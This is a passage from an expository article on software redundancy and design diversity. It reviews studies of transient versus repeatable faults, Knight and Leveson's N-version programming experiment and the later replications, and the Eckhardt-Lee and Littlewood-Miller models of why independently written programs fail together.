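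Gray's explanation was that most faults left in mature software are transient, so the failure usually disappears if the program returns to a clean state and tries again. Programmers call these faults Heisenbugs, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, because observing the program can disturb it and make the failure disappear. One common kind is a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two processes reaches a shared record first. Other Heisenbugs appear only when memory runs out or a device briefly malfunctions. A repeatable fault, or Bohrbug, causes a failure every time the program performs the same operation. Testers can reproduce such failures easily, so Gray expected reviews, trials and months of use to have removed most of these faults.

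To test whether software faults recur when an operation is retried, Gray examined the error logs of one program, the spooler (which queues work for printers), on several dozen systems. Each spooler process checked its own work and stopped if it detected an error, and a partner process then retried the operation. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as repeatable. One of the 132 software faults was repeatable.

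This striking result covers only one program, and only errors that a process detected. If a process had calculated a wrong answer without detecting the error, it would not have stopped, and its partner would not have retried the operation. Gray called the general claim a conjecture and said this was the only experiment he had done. He also cited a study of an IBM operating system in which recovery routines kept the system running after 76% of the software faults they handled. If the remaining 24% were repeatable, the proportion of repeatable faults would be about thirty times what Gray found.

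Lee and Iyer (1995), in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, tested the idea on Tandem's operating system, using failure reports from four months of 1991. Of the 169 software failures they could classify, 138, or 82%, stopped only one processor, so the backup had kept the system going. But they found only 40 cases among those 138 in which the backup had repeated the task without triggering the fault. In 28 others, the backup never had to repeat the task, for example because an operator had typed the command and the system did not resubmit it. Another 22 were failures of backup processes, which would not have existed without the redundancy. Leaving out these last two groups reduces the success rate to 74%.

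One of Lee and Iyer's examples shows how a backup can succeed with faulty code. A process on a busy processor asked for a buffer, a piece of memory for temporary data. None was free, but a fault in the program made it report success anyway. The process then used an invalid memory address and crashed the processor. The backup ran the same faulty code on another processor. Lee and Iyer think a buffer was probably free there, so the faulty lines did no harm.

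The most direct comparison in their data is between those 40 successful repeats and the 17 failures in which the same fault stopped both processors. By that comparison, the second copy failed about 30% of the time after the first had failed. This estimate is probably too high because it leaves out 26 unexplained failures, none of which stopped a second processor. Experienced Tandem engineers also believed that customers left about 80% of software failures unreported, and that most of these had stopped only one processor.

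The rate at which the second copy repeats a failure is P(B given A), so multiplying it by p, the probability that one copy fails, gives the probability that both do. With p = 0.01, the results are:

| Case | How often the second copy repeats the failure | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gray's spooler logs | 1 in 132 | 0.00008 |
| Lee and Iyer's repeated tasks | about 30% | 0.003 |
| Deterministic program, same input and state | always | 0.01 |

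A backup makes failure 132 times rarer at Gray's rate, but only about three times rarer at Lee and Iyer's. A third copy would not necessarily add much because, as Lee and Iyer point out, a fault that stops both members of a pair may also stop all three members of a triple.

In some software, most faults are repeatable rather than transient. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, sorted faults by whether they were easy to isolate or seemed to behave chaotically. They call the chaotic faults *Mandelbugs*. These include race conditions, and a simple retry may overcome them. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) gives the totals for 520 faults in 18 NASA missions: 61.4% were repeatable and 36.5% were Mandelbugs.

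The NASA study counted each fault once, while Gray counted every spooler failure. One fault can cause many failures, so the two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to. But the NASA figures still show that a designer cannot assume that Gray's proportion will hold for a new program, especially one that will run under conditions its testers never tried.

### What the copies share

An identical copy will probably succeed, despite having the same fault, if the trigger is something the copies do not share, such as the timing of events or the free memory on one processor. It will fail too if the trigger is an input that both receive, as when Ariane's two units measured the same flight and the British systems processed the same flight plan.

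Copies can also share a trigger outside the program. If a program crashes when its disk is full, a backup that writes to the same disk will crash too, however long it waits before trying again. Gray therefore saw an advantage in keeping a copy at a distant site with different hardware, administrators and surroundings. The two sites would share only their software, and transient software faults would seldom strike both at once.

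Whether identical copies fail together depends as much on how they run as on their code. In a lockstep design, two processors execute the same instructions at the same moment. This protects well against hardware damage because the undamaged processor continues. But the processors also share the timing and state that trigger a transient software fault, so, as Gray notes, both fail in exactly the same way. Tandem's pairs tolerated software faults better because the two copies were less closely matched. Lee and Iyer likewise credit much of the backups' success to the loose connection between processors, which gave each its own state and sequence of events. Random sampling creates similar differences between instances of an AI model.

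The designer has to balance this against lost work. A backup that copies everything from the primary can continue at once, but it may also copy the corrupted data that caused the failure. A backup that starts with an empty memory avoids this, but has no record of what the primary had half finished. Gray solved this by grouping operations into transactions, which either finish completely or have no effect. After a failure, the system cancels the unfinished transactions and the backup reruns them from the original requests. A transient fault has a good chance of disappearing by then, but a request that triggers the fault will stop the backup too, as the flight plan did in 2023.

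The designer can guard against that kind of fault by correcting the program, keeping the dangerous input away from the backup, or giving the backup different software. The CAA panel questioned NATS at length about why it had not chosen different software for flight plans. NATS replied that the main obstacle was the cost of developing, integrating and checking it. It did use different software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft. Different software adds protection only if the separately written programs fail on different inputs.

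## The N-version programming experiments

N-version programming is the most direct way to give redundant channels different software. Several programmers or teams write programs, called versions, to the same specification without consulting one another. All N versions run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority output. If a design fault makes one version produce a wrong output, the others should outvote it.

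L. Chen and Algirdas Avižienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. If versions fail independently, the formula for a two-out-of-three vote applies. With three versions that each fail on one input in 1,000, a majority would then fail on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, list several bold conclusions that supporters of the method drew from this. Each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and savings on testing would help to pay for the extra versions. Testers could run two versions on thousands of inputs and treat matching outputs as correct, without working out the right answers. One writer suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

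N-version programming depended on the assumption that programmers working separately will seldom leave faults that cause similar errors at the same point. Avižienis called this the method's "fundamental conjecture" in a 1985 paper that Knight and Leveson quote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Some engineers already relied on N-version programming. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and a disagreement turned the lights red. The A310 could land without the system and the trains could stop, so the main danger was that both versions would make the same error.

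Nobody had properly tested how often different versions would share an error. In two earlier experiments, the researchers had counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, which would hide any shared error.

### The launch-interceptor experiment

John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, designed their experiment to test independence. Nine students in Virginia and 18 in Irvine each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system, a task that came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 geometrical conditions, such as whether a group of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

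The students were final-year undergraduates or graduate students. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could use any reference books. An earlier experiment with the same task had exposed ambiguities in the specification, which Knight and Leveson corrected before they began.

Each student received 15 inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from every version and hidden the dependence they wanted to measure.

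All 27 versions then ran on the same million random inputs. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and Knight and Leveson estimate that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million of them. For each input, a version had to produce the launch decision and 240 intermediate results, all of them true-or-false values. A reference program, which had already run on several million test cases, supplied the correct values. A version failed if any of its 241 values differed from these or if it stopped with an error.

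The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, or 0.07%. The worst failed on just under 1%. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight versions failed on two of them.

### What independence predicts

A coincident failure is the failure of two or more versions on the same input. Some would occur by chance even if the versions failed independently, and the published failure rates are enough to calculate how many. If version 1 fails with probability p₁, version 2 with probability p₂ and so on, the probability that none of the 27 fails is

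P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

If P₀ is the probability that no version fails on an input and P₁ the probability that exactly one does, then the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Assuming independence, the published failure rates give P₀ = 0.981165 and P₁ = 0.018708, so this probability is about 0.000127. In a million inputs, about 127 should therefore produce coincident failures, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

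| Versions that failed on the input | Inputs in the experiment | Inputs predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 983,539 | 981,165 |
| One | 15,206 | 18,708 |
| Two | 551 | 126 |
| Three or more | 704 | fewer than 1 |

Both columns total 18,962 failures, but in the experiment these fell on fewer inputs. The mismatch is greatest in the last row. Three versions should almost never have failed together, but they did so more often than exactly two did.

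Knight and Leveson tested whether chance could explain the difference. If the versions were independent, the number of inputs with coincident failures would vary around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 11. Their test statistic, z, measures how many standard deviations separate the observed number from the expected one:

z = (1,255 − expected number) / standard deviation

They obtained z = 100.51. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

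A large z shows that the dependence is real, but z also grows with the number of tests and does not measure how much harm the dependence does. The failure counts give a more useful measure. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs of versions, both members failed on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single version. So when one version failed, a second chosen at random also failed about 1.8% of the time, which means that adding the second version made failure about 54 times rarer. An identical copy of a deterministic program would have given no improvement, while versions that failed independently would have made failure almost 2,000 times rarer.

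Some combinations were much worse than average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, also failed on all of them. Version 7 failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14 both failed on the same 71 and on many others. A majority vote among versions 7, 12 and 14 could therefore do no better than version 7 alone.

### The faults behind the failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved two or more versions. One of these shared faults was in checking whether three points lie on a line. A program can do this by treating one point as the corner of an angle and measuring the angle between the other two. The points lie on a line if the angle is zero, with the other two in the same direction from the corner, or if it is 180 degrees, with them in opposite directions. More than one programmer forgot the second case.

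This fault caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another because the two programs differed elsewhere. But the first version failed every time the second did.

In another shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the cosine changes very little near 0 and 180 degrees, so with limited precision the two methods can disagree in borderline cases. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their versions, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. Programmers can therefore make the same mistake without causing many coincident failures.

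Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or error in the specification. They blamed the two faults described here on a poor understanding of geometry and of computer arithmetic. Separating the programmers does not correct gaps in knowledge that many of them share. The students also gave "surprisingly similar" answers about which parts of the task they had found hardest.

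Another possible reason why so many of the faults were shared is that compilers and tests remove careless, individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so misconceptions make up a larger share of the faults that remain. But the 200 acceptance tests could not have removed many rare faults of either kind. If those tests resembled the later million, a fault that caused 231 failures in a million tests had less than a 5% chance of causing at least one failure in 200 tests.

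Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to the program text. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors. In others the errors seemed unrelated, and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, but still caused failures on the same inputs. They attributed this to special cases in the input that are hard to handle in several parts of the solution. For example, three echoes in a straight line might make one program mishandle an angle and another divide by zero while looking for a circle through the points.

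So comparing the programs' faults is not enough to tell whether the versions will fail together, a point that became important in the argument that followed.

### Objections and replies

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson replied around 1990, quoting the criticisms one by one.

Avižienis dismissed the students as "classroom programmers" working by a casual process. Knight and Leveson answered that all the university experiments used students, including those at UCLA. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that person's version had failures that correlated with those in the version by a student who had none. One programmer can't show how professionals in general would do. Knight and Leveson also thought that students might make more random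 errors than professionals, in which case the professionals' errors would be more alike.

The critics also considered the versions poor because Knight and Leveson had not imposed a development method. But the versions' average failure rate was 0.0007, whereas the rate in Kelly's experiment at UCLA was 0.27. Knight and Leveson admit that this comparison is a little unfair, because Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs deliberately. Their stronger reply was that they had followed the method as Avižienis's own papers defined it, which was to write N versions independently.

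Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson agreed that their process would not be adequate for such software, but said they had never claimed it was. The students had tested their own programs first, and the 200 tests only checked that each version was good enough to include. Knight and Leveson also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions of another program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. People who choose test cases may overlook the same special cases as people who write programs.

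Knight and Leveson's task was small, with a six-page specification and programs of a few hundred lines. UCLA's later flight-control experiment had a 64-page specification, and Avižienis and Lyu argued that a larger task gives programmers more room to differ. Knight and Leveson replied that both tasks were tiny by industrial standards, since even a medium-sized industrial program has at least 50,000 lines. The UCLA specification was also long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left less room for the versions to differ. This reply answers the comparison with UCLA but leaves open whether the result holds for large programs. In their original article, Knight and Leveson had limited their result to small parts of a larger system.

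Joseph also objected to counting the system as failed when the wrong versions disagree and leave no majority. Knight and Leveson counted these cases as failures because the system had not done its job. Their rule is too strict for the Gothenburg signals, which could turn red instead, but not for a rocket in flight, which needs an answer. In any case, a later recount, with a separate vote on each of the 241 values, gave identical results.

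The critics' best evidence was the UCLA flight-control experiment, in which six teams each used a different programming language. Of the 82 faults that the researchers removed before accepting the versions, only one pair was identical. Later testing found five more faults, two of them identical. Knight and Leveson objected that the experiment counted faults, and that different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA group had not published failure rates or tested for independence, so its results could not contradict Knight and Leveson's. The two also pointed out that identical faults made up a much larger share of those found after acceptance. That fits the idea that shared faults survive testing, although one pair is very little evidence.

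Some of the disagreement arose because the two sides made different claims. Avižienis had said that similar errors were unlikely, without saying how unlikely, and Knight and Leveson considered such a claim untestable. They instead tested the stronger assumption that the versions' failures are statistically independent. Engineers might find N-version programming worthwhile even though that assumption is false.

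Knight and Leveson concluded that independence did not hold for this one program, and that reliability estimates based on independence may therefore be too optimistic. They did not say that N-version programming fails to improve reliability or that nobody should use it, but they said it would not be their first choice and that engineers should not rely on it for extreme reliability without better evidence.

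For critical systems in airliners, extreme reliability means no more than about one failure in a billion hours. That is more than 100,000 years, so no test of a finished system can confirm such a rate directly. Engineers could instead calculate the rate by multiplying the higher failure rates of separate versions, but only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates either.

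### The same task in 1985 and 2002

NASA sponsored a larger experiment that met some of these objections. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) analysed 20 versions that 60 programmers from four universities had developed and certified. Knight and one of his critics, Kelly, were both co-authors. Each version had to calculate a vehicle's acceleration from eight accelerometers, even when some had failed. The versions had to pass 1,196 certification tests, about six times as many as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, before running on about 920,000 further inputs.

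The versions again failed together more often than independent versions would have. Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.006 for a single version and 0.0002 for three versions with voting, so voting made failure about 30 times rarer. If the versions had been independent, the three-version rate would have been no higher than about 0.0001.

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, a report on a twenty-version experiment, gives a milder picture of shared faults. The testers found 61 distinct faults, seven of which occurred in similar form in several versions, one of them in as many as 14. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Programming the versions separately does not remove this coupling factor, because every version starts from the same specification.

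In 2002, 34 teams at the Chinese University of Hong Kong repeated the NASA task, using a corrected specification. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) compares the two experiments. Each Hong Kong team had four undergraduates and wrote in C, while the NASA teams were American graduate students who wrote in Pascal. The two groups still made some of the same mistakes. For example, 11 NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams left out the required step of reducing each sensor reading to 12 bits.

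About 1,200 acceptance tests removed the faults of this sort in Hong Kong. Thirty of the 34 versions then ran on 100,000 random inputs without failing. The other four produced 4,731 failures between them:

| Version | Failures in 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| 22 | 618 |
| 29 | 2,760 |
| 32 | 2 |
| 34 | 1,351 |

Versions 22 and 34 failed together on 25 inputs, and versions 29 and 34 on 32. No other pair failed together. The total of 57 coincident failures was slightly below the 62 or so expected if the four versions had failed independently at their observed rates. Individual pairs differed more from the numbers expected under independence, which were about 8 for versions 22 and 34, and about 17 for versions 22 and 29, which never failed together.

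This is the best support for the critics' view that a careful process can reduce dependence. But it comes from only four faulty versions, and one of them, version 34, was so badly written that its programmers had hard-coded answers for particular test cases. The NASA versions had passed nearly the same tests and still showed strong dependence. The improved specification may explain the difference, but so may the change of programming language, the larger teams or luck.

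### Several versions or one good version

In 1997 Les Hatton accepted that versions do not fail independently, but argued that N-version programming is still worth its cost. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) set out and criticise his argument in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. The argument concerns a company that can afford either three versions of ordinary quality or one version built with three times the effort. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average three-version vote failed 19 times less often than the average single version. Hatton doubted that extra effort could make one version 19 times better. He also thought the advantage of voting would increase as the versions improved.

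Littlewood and colleagues tested this last assumption on existing data. To imitate a better development process, they removed the least reliable of Knight and Leveson's versions, one at a time, and recalculated the gain from voting. For the NASA experiment, they compared conditions in which the versions were more or less reliable, depending on how many sensors had failed before the calculation began and whether another failed during it.

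| Versions and conditions | One version fails | Vote of three fails | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, all 27 versions | 0.000698 | 0.0000367 | 19 |
| Without the worst 4 | 0.000191 | 0.0000258 | 7 |
| Without the worst 9 | 0.000070 | 0.0000015 | 47 |
| Without the worst 15 | 0.000017 | 0.0000002 | 92 |
| NASA, two sensors failed before, one during | 0.0289 | 0.0024 | 12 |
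| NASA, one failed before, one during | 0.0064 | 0.0001 | 64 |
| NASA, none failed before or during | 0.000073 | 0.000017 | 4.3 |
| NASA, one failed before, none during | 0.000038 | 0.000018 | 2.1 |

Knight and Leveson's data roughly support Hatton, since the gain from voting eventually rises as the versions get better. The NASA data show the opposite tendency. In the conditions where single versions were most reliable, majority voting among three versions only halved the failure rate. The majority failed about 18 times in a million, compared with about four times in a billion expected from independent versions with the same reliability.

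Neither trend is smooth. Removing the four worst of Knight and Leveson's versions lowered the gain from 19 to 7, and the gain of 92 depends on twelve remaining versions, which failed together on only about four inputs. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to answer this question, but their preliminary modelling also showed that dependence can rise or fall as programs improve. Designers therefore can't rely on Hatton's rule in general, and they can't find out whether dependence will rise or fall in a particular project without measuring it, which is very difficult when failures are rare.

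Individual versions also differ in reliability, which averages don't show. Eight of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed less often than a vote of three did on average. A company that could identify one of these eight would have done better using it alone than using a typical three-version system, but identifying it would take a great deal of testing. Using three versions at least reduces the risk of depending on a bad one.

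Hatton's argument also depends on the cost of producing versions. Each additional version used to cost roughly as much as the first, but *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) describes how language models have greatly reduced this cost and led people to experiment with many versions again.

### Thousands of programs for one task

With 27 versions or fewer, researchers could not tell how much their results depended on a few programmers or a single task. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Van der Meulen, 2008) avoided this problem by using programs from the Online Judge, a programming contest website at the University of Valladolid in Spain. People worldwide submitted solutions to about 1,500 problems, and the site reported whether each solution was correct. The collection held more than 2.5 million programs. Most of the programmers were aged 18 to 25.

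Van der Meulen ran the programs for selected problems on thousands of inputs each and recorded where each program failed. He used only each author's first submission and left out programs that failed on every input. He then calculated how often two randomly chosen programs would fail on the same input. This measures how often a pair would fail if one working channel were enough, or if any disagreement led to a safe state. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, examined 36,123 programs for one problem in detail, then checked the findings on 89,402 programs for 60 problems.

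Unreliable programs failed almost independently. To test better ones, van der Meulen removed the worst programs from the collection step by step. As the average reliability rose, pairs of programs fell further short of the reliability that independence predicts. For reliable programs, adding a second version made failure about 100 times rarer on average. If each program failed on one input in 10,000, independent failures would have made it 10,000 times rarer.

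This is about twice the average gain from a second version in Knight and Leveson's experiment, so the two results agree fairly well despite different programmers, tasks and decades.

Pairs of programs written in different languages (C, C++ or Pascal) did only slightly better than pairs written in the same language. The clearest difference between languages was in loops that count from one number to another, where Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes and C and C++ programmers made many. Pascal's simpler notation for such loops may explain this.

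The contest programs are limited evidence about industrial software. They are tens to hundreds of lines long, about the size of one routine in a large system. Nobody supervised the programmers, so some may have copied from each other. Van der Meulen checked the programs for several problems with a tool that detects copying and found a fair amount, but mostly of correct programs, and probably by people using two accounts. Extra correct programs raise the average reliability a little without changing which faults occur together.

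The collection is large enough to show how common individual mistakes are. One problem, known as "3n+1", gives the program two numbers and asks for the longest sequence that a simple rule produces from any starting point between them. Of the 13,575 people who tried it, 8,069 got it wrong at the first attempt. They did so in 1,012 different ways, counting two programs as the same if they failed on exactly the same inputs, but a few mistakes were very common. About 26% of the first attempts did not allow for the first number being larger than the second.

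At least 26% of these programs would therefore fail on an input with the larger number first. Two programmers working independently would both make this mistake about 7% of the time, and their programs would then fail together on every such input. Data like these let van der Meulen plot the difficulty function, which earlier researchers had known only in theory. It gives, for each input, the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on it.

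## Why independently written programs fail together, and when diversity helps

Several programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs, such as a "3n+1" pair with the larger number first. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that differences in difficulty between inputs alone make programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers never communicate. Their report appeared a year before Knight and Leveson's results.

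### The Eckhardt and Lee model

Teams could write many different programs from one specification, some more likely than others. Eckhardt and Lee treat the program a team writes as a random draw from these, so two teams working separately make two separate draws. The input, x, is also drawn at random, with a probability equal to how often it occurs in use.

The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on input x. Let E[…] stand for an average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The probability that one version fails is then

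P(one fails) = E[θ]

Now take two versions and hold the input fixed. The teams worked separately, so on this input both versions fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The average of the squares is usually larger than the square of the average. The difference is the variance, Var(θ), which measures how widely θ varies around its average:

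Var(θ) = E[(θ − E[θ])²] = E[θ²] − (E[θ])²

Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If the versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (E[θ])², without the variance term. The variance is an average of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value for every input that occurs. Separate development therefore gives independent failures only if all those inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

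Suppose that 1% of inputs each cause failures in half of all the versions that teams might write, and the other 99% cause none. One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Two versions both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. If their failures were independent, that probability would be 0.005² = 0.000025, a hundred times lower.

The versions in this example are independent on any given input. They become dependent because nobody knows in advance which input will come next. If one version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other version has a 50% chance of failing too. In general, dividing the probability that both fail by E[θ] gives

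P(second fails given that the first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

which here is 0.005 + 0.495 = 0.5.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini stress how favourable the model's assumptions are in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). Even two completely separate draws do not produce independent failures. Supporters of N-version programming might regard such separation as an ideal that no real project could reach, since real teams receive the same corrections to the specification and may share other influences.

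The model also helps explain why van der Meulen's unreliable programs failed almost independently while his reliable ones did not. Since θ cannot exceed 1, the probability that both versions fail cannot exceed E[θ]. This probability is therefore at most 1/E[θ] times the probability expected if they failed independently. That ratio cannot exceed 2 for programs that fail half the time, but it could be as high as 10,000 for programs that fail on one input in 10,000. In Knight and Leveson's data, the standard deviation of θ is about 0.0035, five times its average.

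### What uneven difficulty does to voting

In each row of this table, a single version fails with probability 0.005:

| Pattern of difficulty | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 0.5% of versions | 0.000025 | 0.000075 |
| 10% of inputs defeat 5% of versions | 0.00025 | 0.00073 |
| 1% of inputs defeat 50% of versions | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.625% of inputs defeat 80% of versions | 0.004 | 0.0056 |
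| 0.5% of inputs defeat every version | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The top row is the independent case. The bottom row gives the same result as identical copies of a deterministic program. In the rows between, majority voting loses its benefit sooner than a pair that needs only one working version. If half of all versions fail on an input, a majority of three is as likely to be wrong as a single version. If 80% fail on it, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time, so voting makes the system worse than a single version.

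A large enough panel will almost always vote correctly on an input where fewer than half of all versions fail, and wrongly where more than half fail. Eckhardt and Lee showed that as versions are added, the panel's failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all versions fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail. Adding versions therefore does not bring the failure rate towards zero if there are inputs on which at least half of all versions fail.

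They illustrated this with invented distributions, since nobody had measured a real one. In one, no version failed on about 99% of inputs, 10% of versions failed on the hardest inputs, and a single version failed on two inputs in 10,000. Voting among five versions made failure about a hundred times rarer, but would have made it more than 100,000 times rarer if the versions had failed independently. Reducing the failure probability below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five under independence. In another example, reliability peaked at seven versions and fell as more were added, though it stayed above that of a single version. This can happen when slightly more than half of all versions fail on some inputs, because a large group is less likely than a small one to have a correct majority on those inputs by chance.

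### How unrelated faults come to share inputs

Besides the difficulty of the problem, an effect called error masking can make θ uneven (Bishop, 1995, *Review of Software Design Diversity*). Suppose a program should output 1 if any of several conditions holds, and a fault sometimes makes it treat a false condition as true. If another condition holds, the output should be 1 anyway, so the error causes a failure only on inputs for which every condition is false. A second version may have an unrelated fault in a different condition, but the same inputs expose it.

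Let P₀ be the probability that the correct output is 0, and suppose that internal errors in the two versions occur independently, with probabilities a and b. The versions then fail with probabilities P₀a and P₀b, and they fail together with probability P₀ab. Multiplying the two failure rates gives P₀²ab, which is too low by a factor of 1/P₀. If the correct output is 0 on 1% of inputs, the versions fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though the programmers made different mistakes.

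The launch-interceptor program has many steps of this kind. Bishop estimates that masking alone could make its coincident failures ten to a hundred times more frequent than if the versions failed independently. He suggests that the task may be close to a worst case for masking, so Knight and Leveson's figures may not apply to other programs. But NASA's accelerometer task left little room for masking, and its versions also failed together, mostly because they contained similar faults. Two dissimilar faults also caused many coincident failures. Both were in the part of the program that identifies broken sensors, so both tended to cause failures when a sensor's status changed.

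### Making difficulty differ between versions

Hard inputs would matter less if they were hard for only one of the teams. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different development methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Call the methods A and B, with difficulty functions θA and θB. On a given input x, a version from each method fails with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

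P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance, defined as

Cov(θA, θB) = E[(θA − E[θA]) × (θB − E[θB])]

The covariance is positive if inputs that are harder than average for one method also tend to be harder than average for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier. When both teams use the same method, the covariance equals Var(θ) and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, versions written with two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

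Suppose methods A and B have trouble with only two groups of inputs, each making up 1% of the total. Group 1 is harder for method A, and group 2 is harder for method B to the same degree. Every version fails with probability 0.005, so if failures were independent, any pair would fail together with probability 0.000025.

| Share of A's versions that fail on group 1 and on group 2 (reversed for B) | Two versions from A both fail | One from A and one from B both fail |
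|---|---|---|
| 50% and 0% | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 49.9% and 0.1% | 0.0025 | 0.00001 |
| 45% and 5% | 0.00205 | 0.00045 |
| 25% and 25% | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |

In the top two rows, joint failures are rarer than independence predicts. In the third they are more common, although the methods have very different weaknesses and 95% of B's versions handle A's hard inputs correctly. A 5% failure rate on those inputs is still ten times B's overall rate of 0.5%, so the mixed pair fails together 18 times more often than independence predicts. To do better than independence in this example, each method would have to fail less than about 0.25% of the time on the other's hard group. In general, a mixed pair does better than independence only if B's versions fail less often on the inputs that defeat A's than on inputs overall.

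Two programs can have faults that never cause a failure on the same input, but this is hard to arrange. Bishop describes an example from a follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software, for which teams in England, Norway and Finland had written reactor protection programs. Two of the programs had faults in similar functions with a one-bit output. One fault could only produce a 1 when the right answer was 0, and the other could only produce a 0 when the right answer was 1, so they never caused a failure on the same input.

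Littlewood and Miller found that the correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived, and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Estimating the correlation took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, far more than any company would write for one product.

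A second method can still help when the covariance is positive. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, E[θAθB] is at most the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed pair is therefore at least as good as the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, but it can be worse than an all-A pair if B's versions are much less reliable than A's. In the third row of the table, the methods are equally reliable, and the versions in a mixed pair fail together less than a quarter as often as two versions from A.

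The advantage does not always carry over to voting. Suppose versions from methods A and B always fail on one group of inputs, those from A and C on a second group, and those from B and C on a third, with 0.25% of inputs in each group. Each version fails on 0.5% of inputs, but a majority vote among one version from each method fails on 0.75%, because two of the three versions fail on every input in these groups. A vote among three versions from method A would fail on 0.5%. Littlewood and Miller recommend spreading versions evenly over the available methods, such as two from A, two from B and one from C, for systems that need only one working version, assuming that the methods are otherwise equally good.

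Designers can also vary the input instead of the program. In a 1988 experiment described by Littlewood and colleagues, Ammann and Knight reran some of the launch-interceptor programs on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail. Depending on the fault, the program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time. Altering the input takes much less work than writing a second program, but it helps only if a small change is enough to avoid the fault and still leads to an acceptable answer.

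These formulas all describe averages over the programs that teams might write, but a company has to rely on the particular versions it gets. Two versions may share none of their failures or all of them. Diversity can reduce the risk of a bad result by more than it improves the average. In Littlewood and colleagues' hypothetical example, adding a second version only halves the average failure probability, from 0.001 to 0.0005, but the upper limit that an engineer could promise with 99% confidence falls tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001. This would happen if good versions shared a few faults, while the extra faults in bad versions affected different inputs.

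### Why testing cannot establish independence

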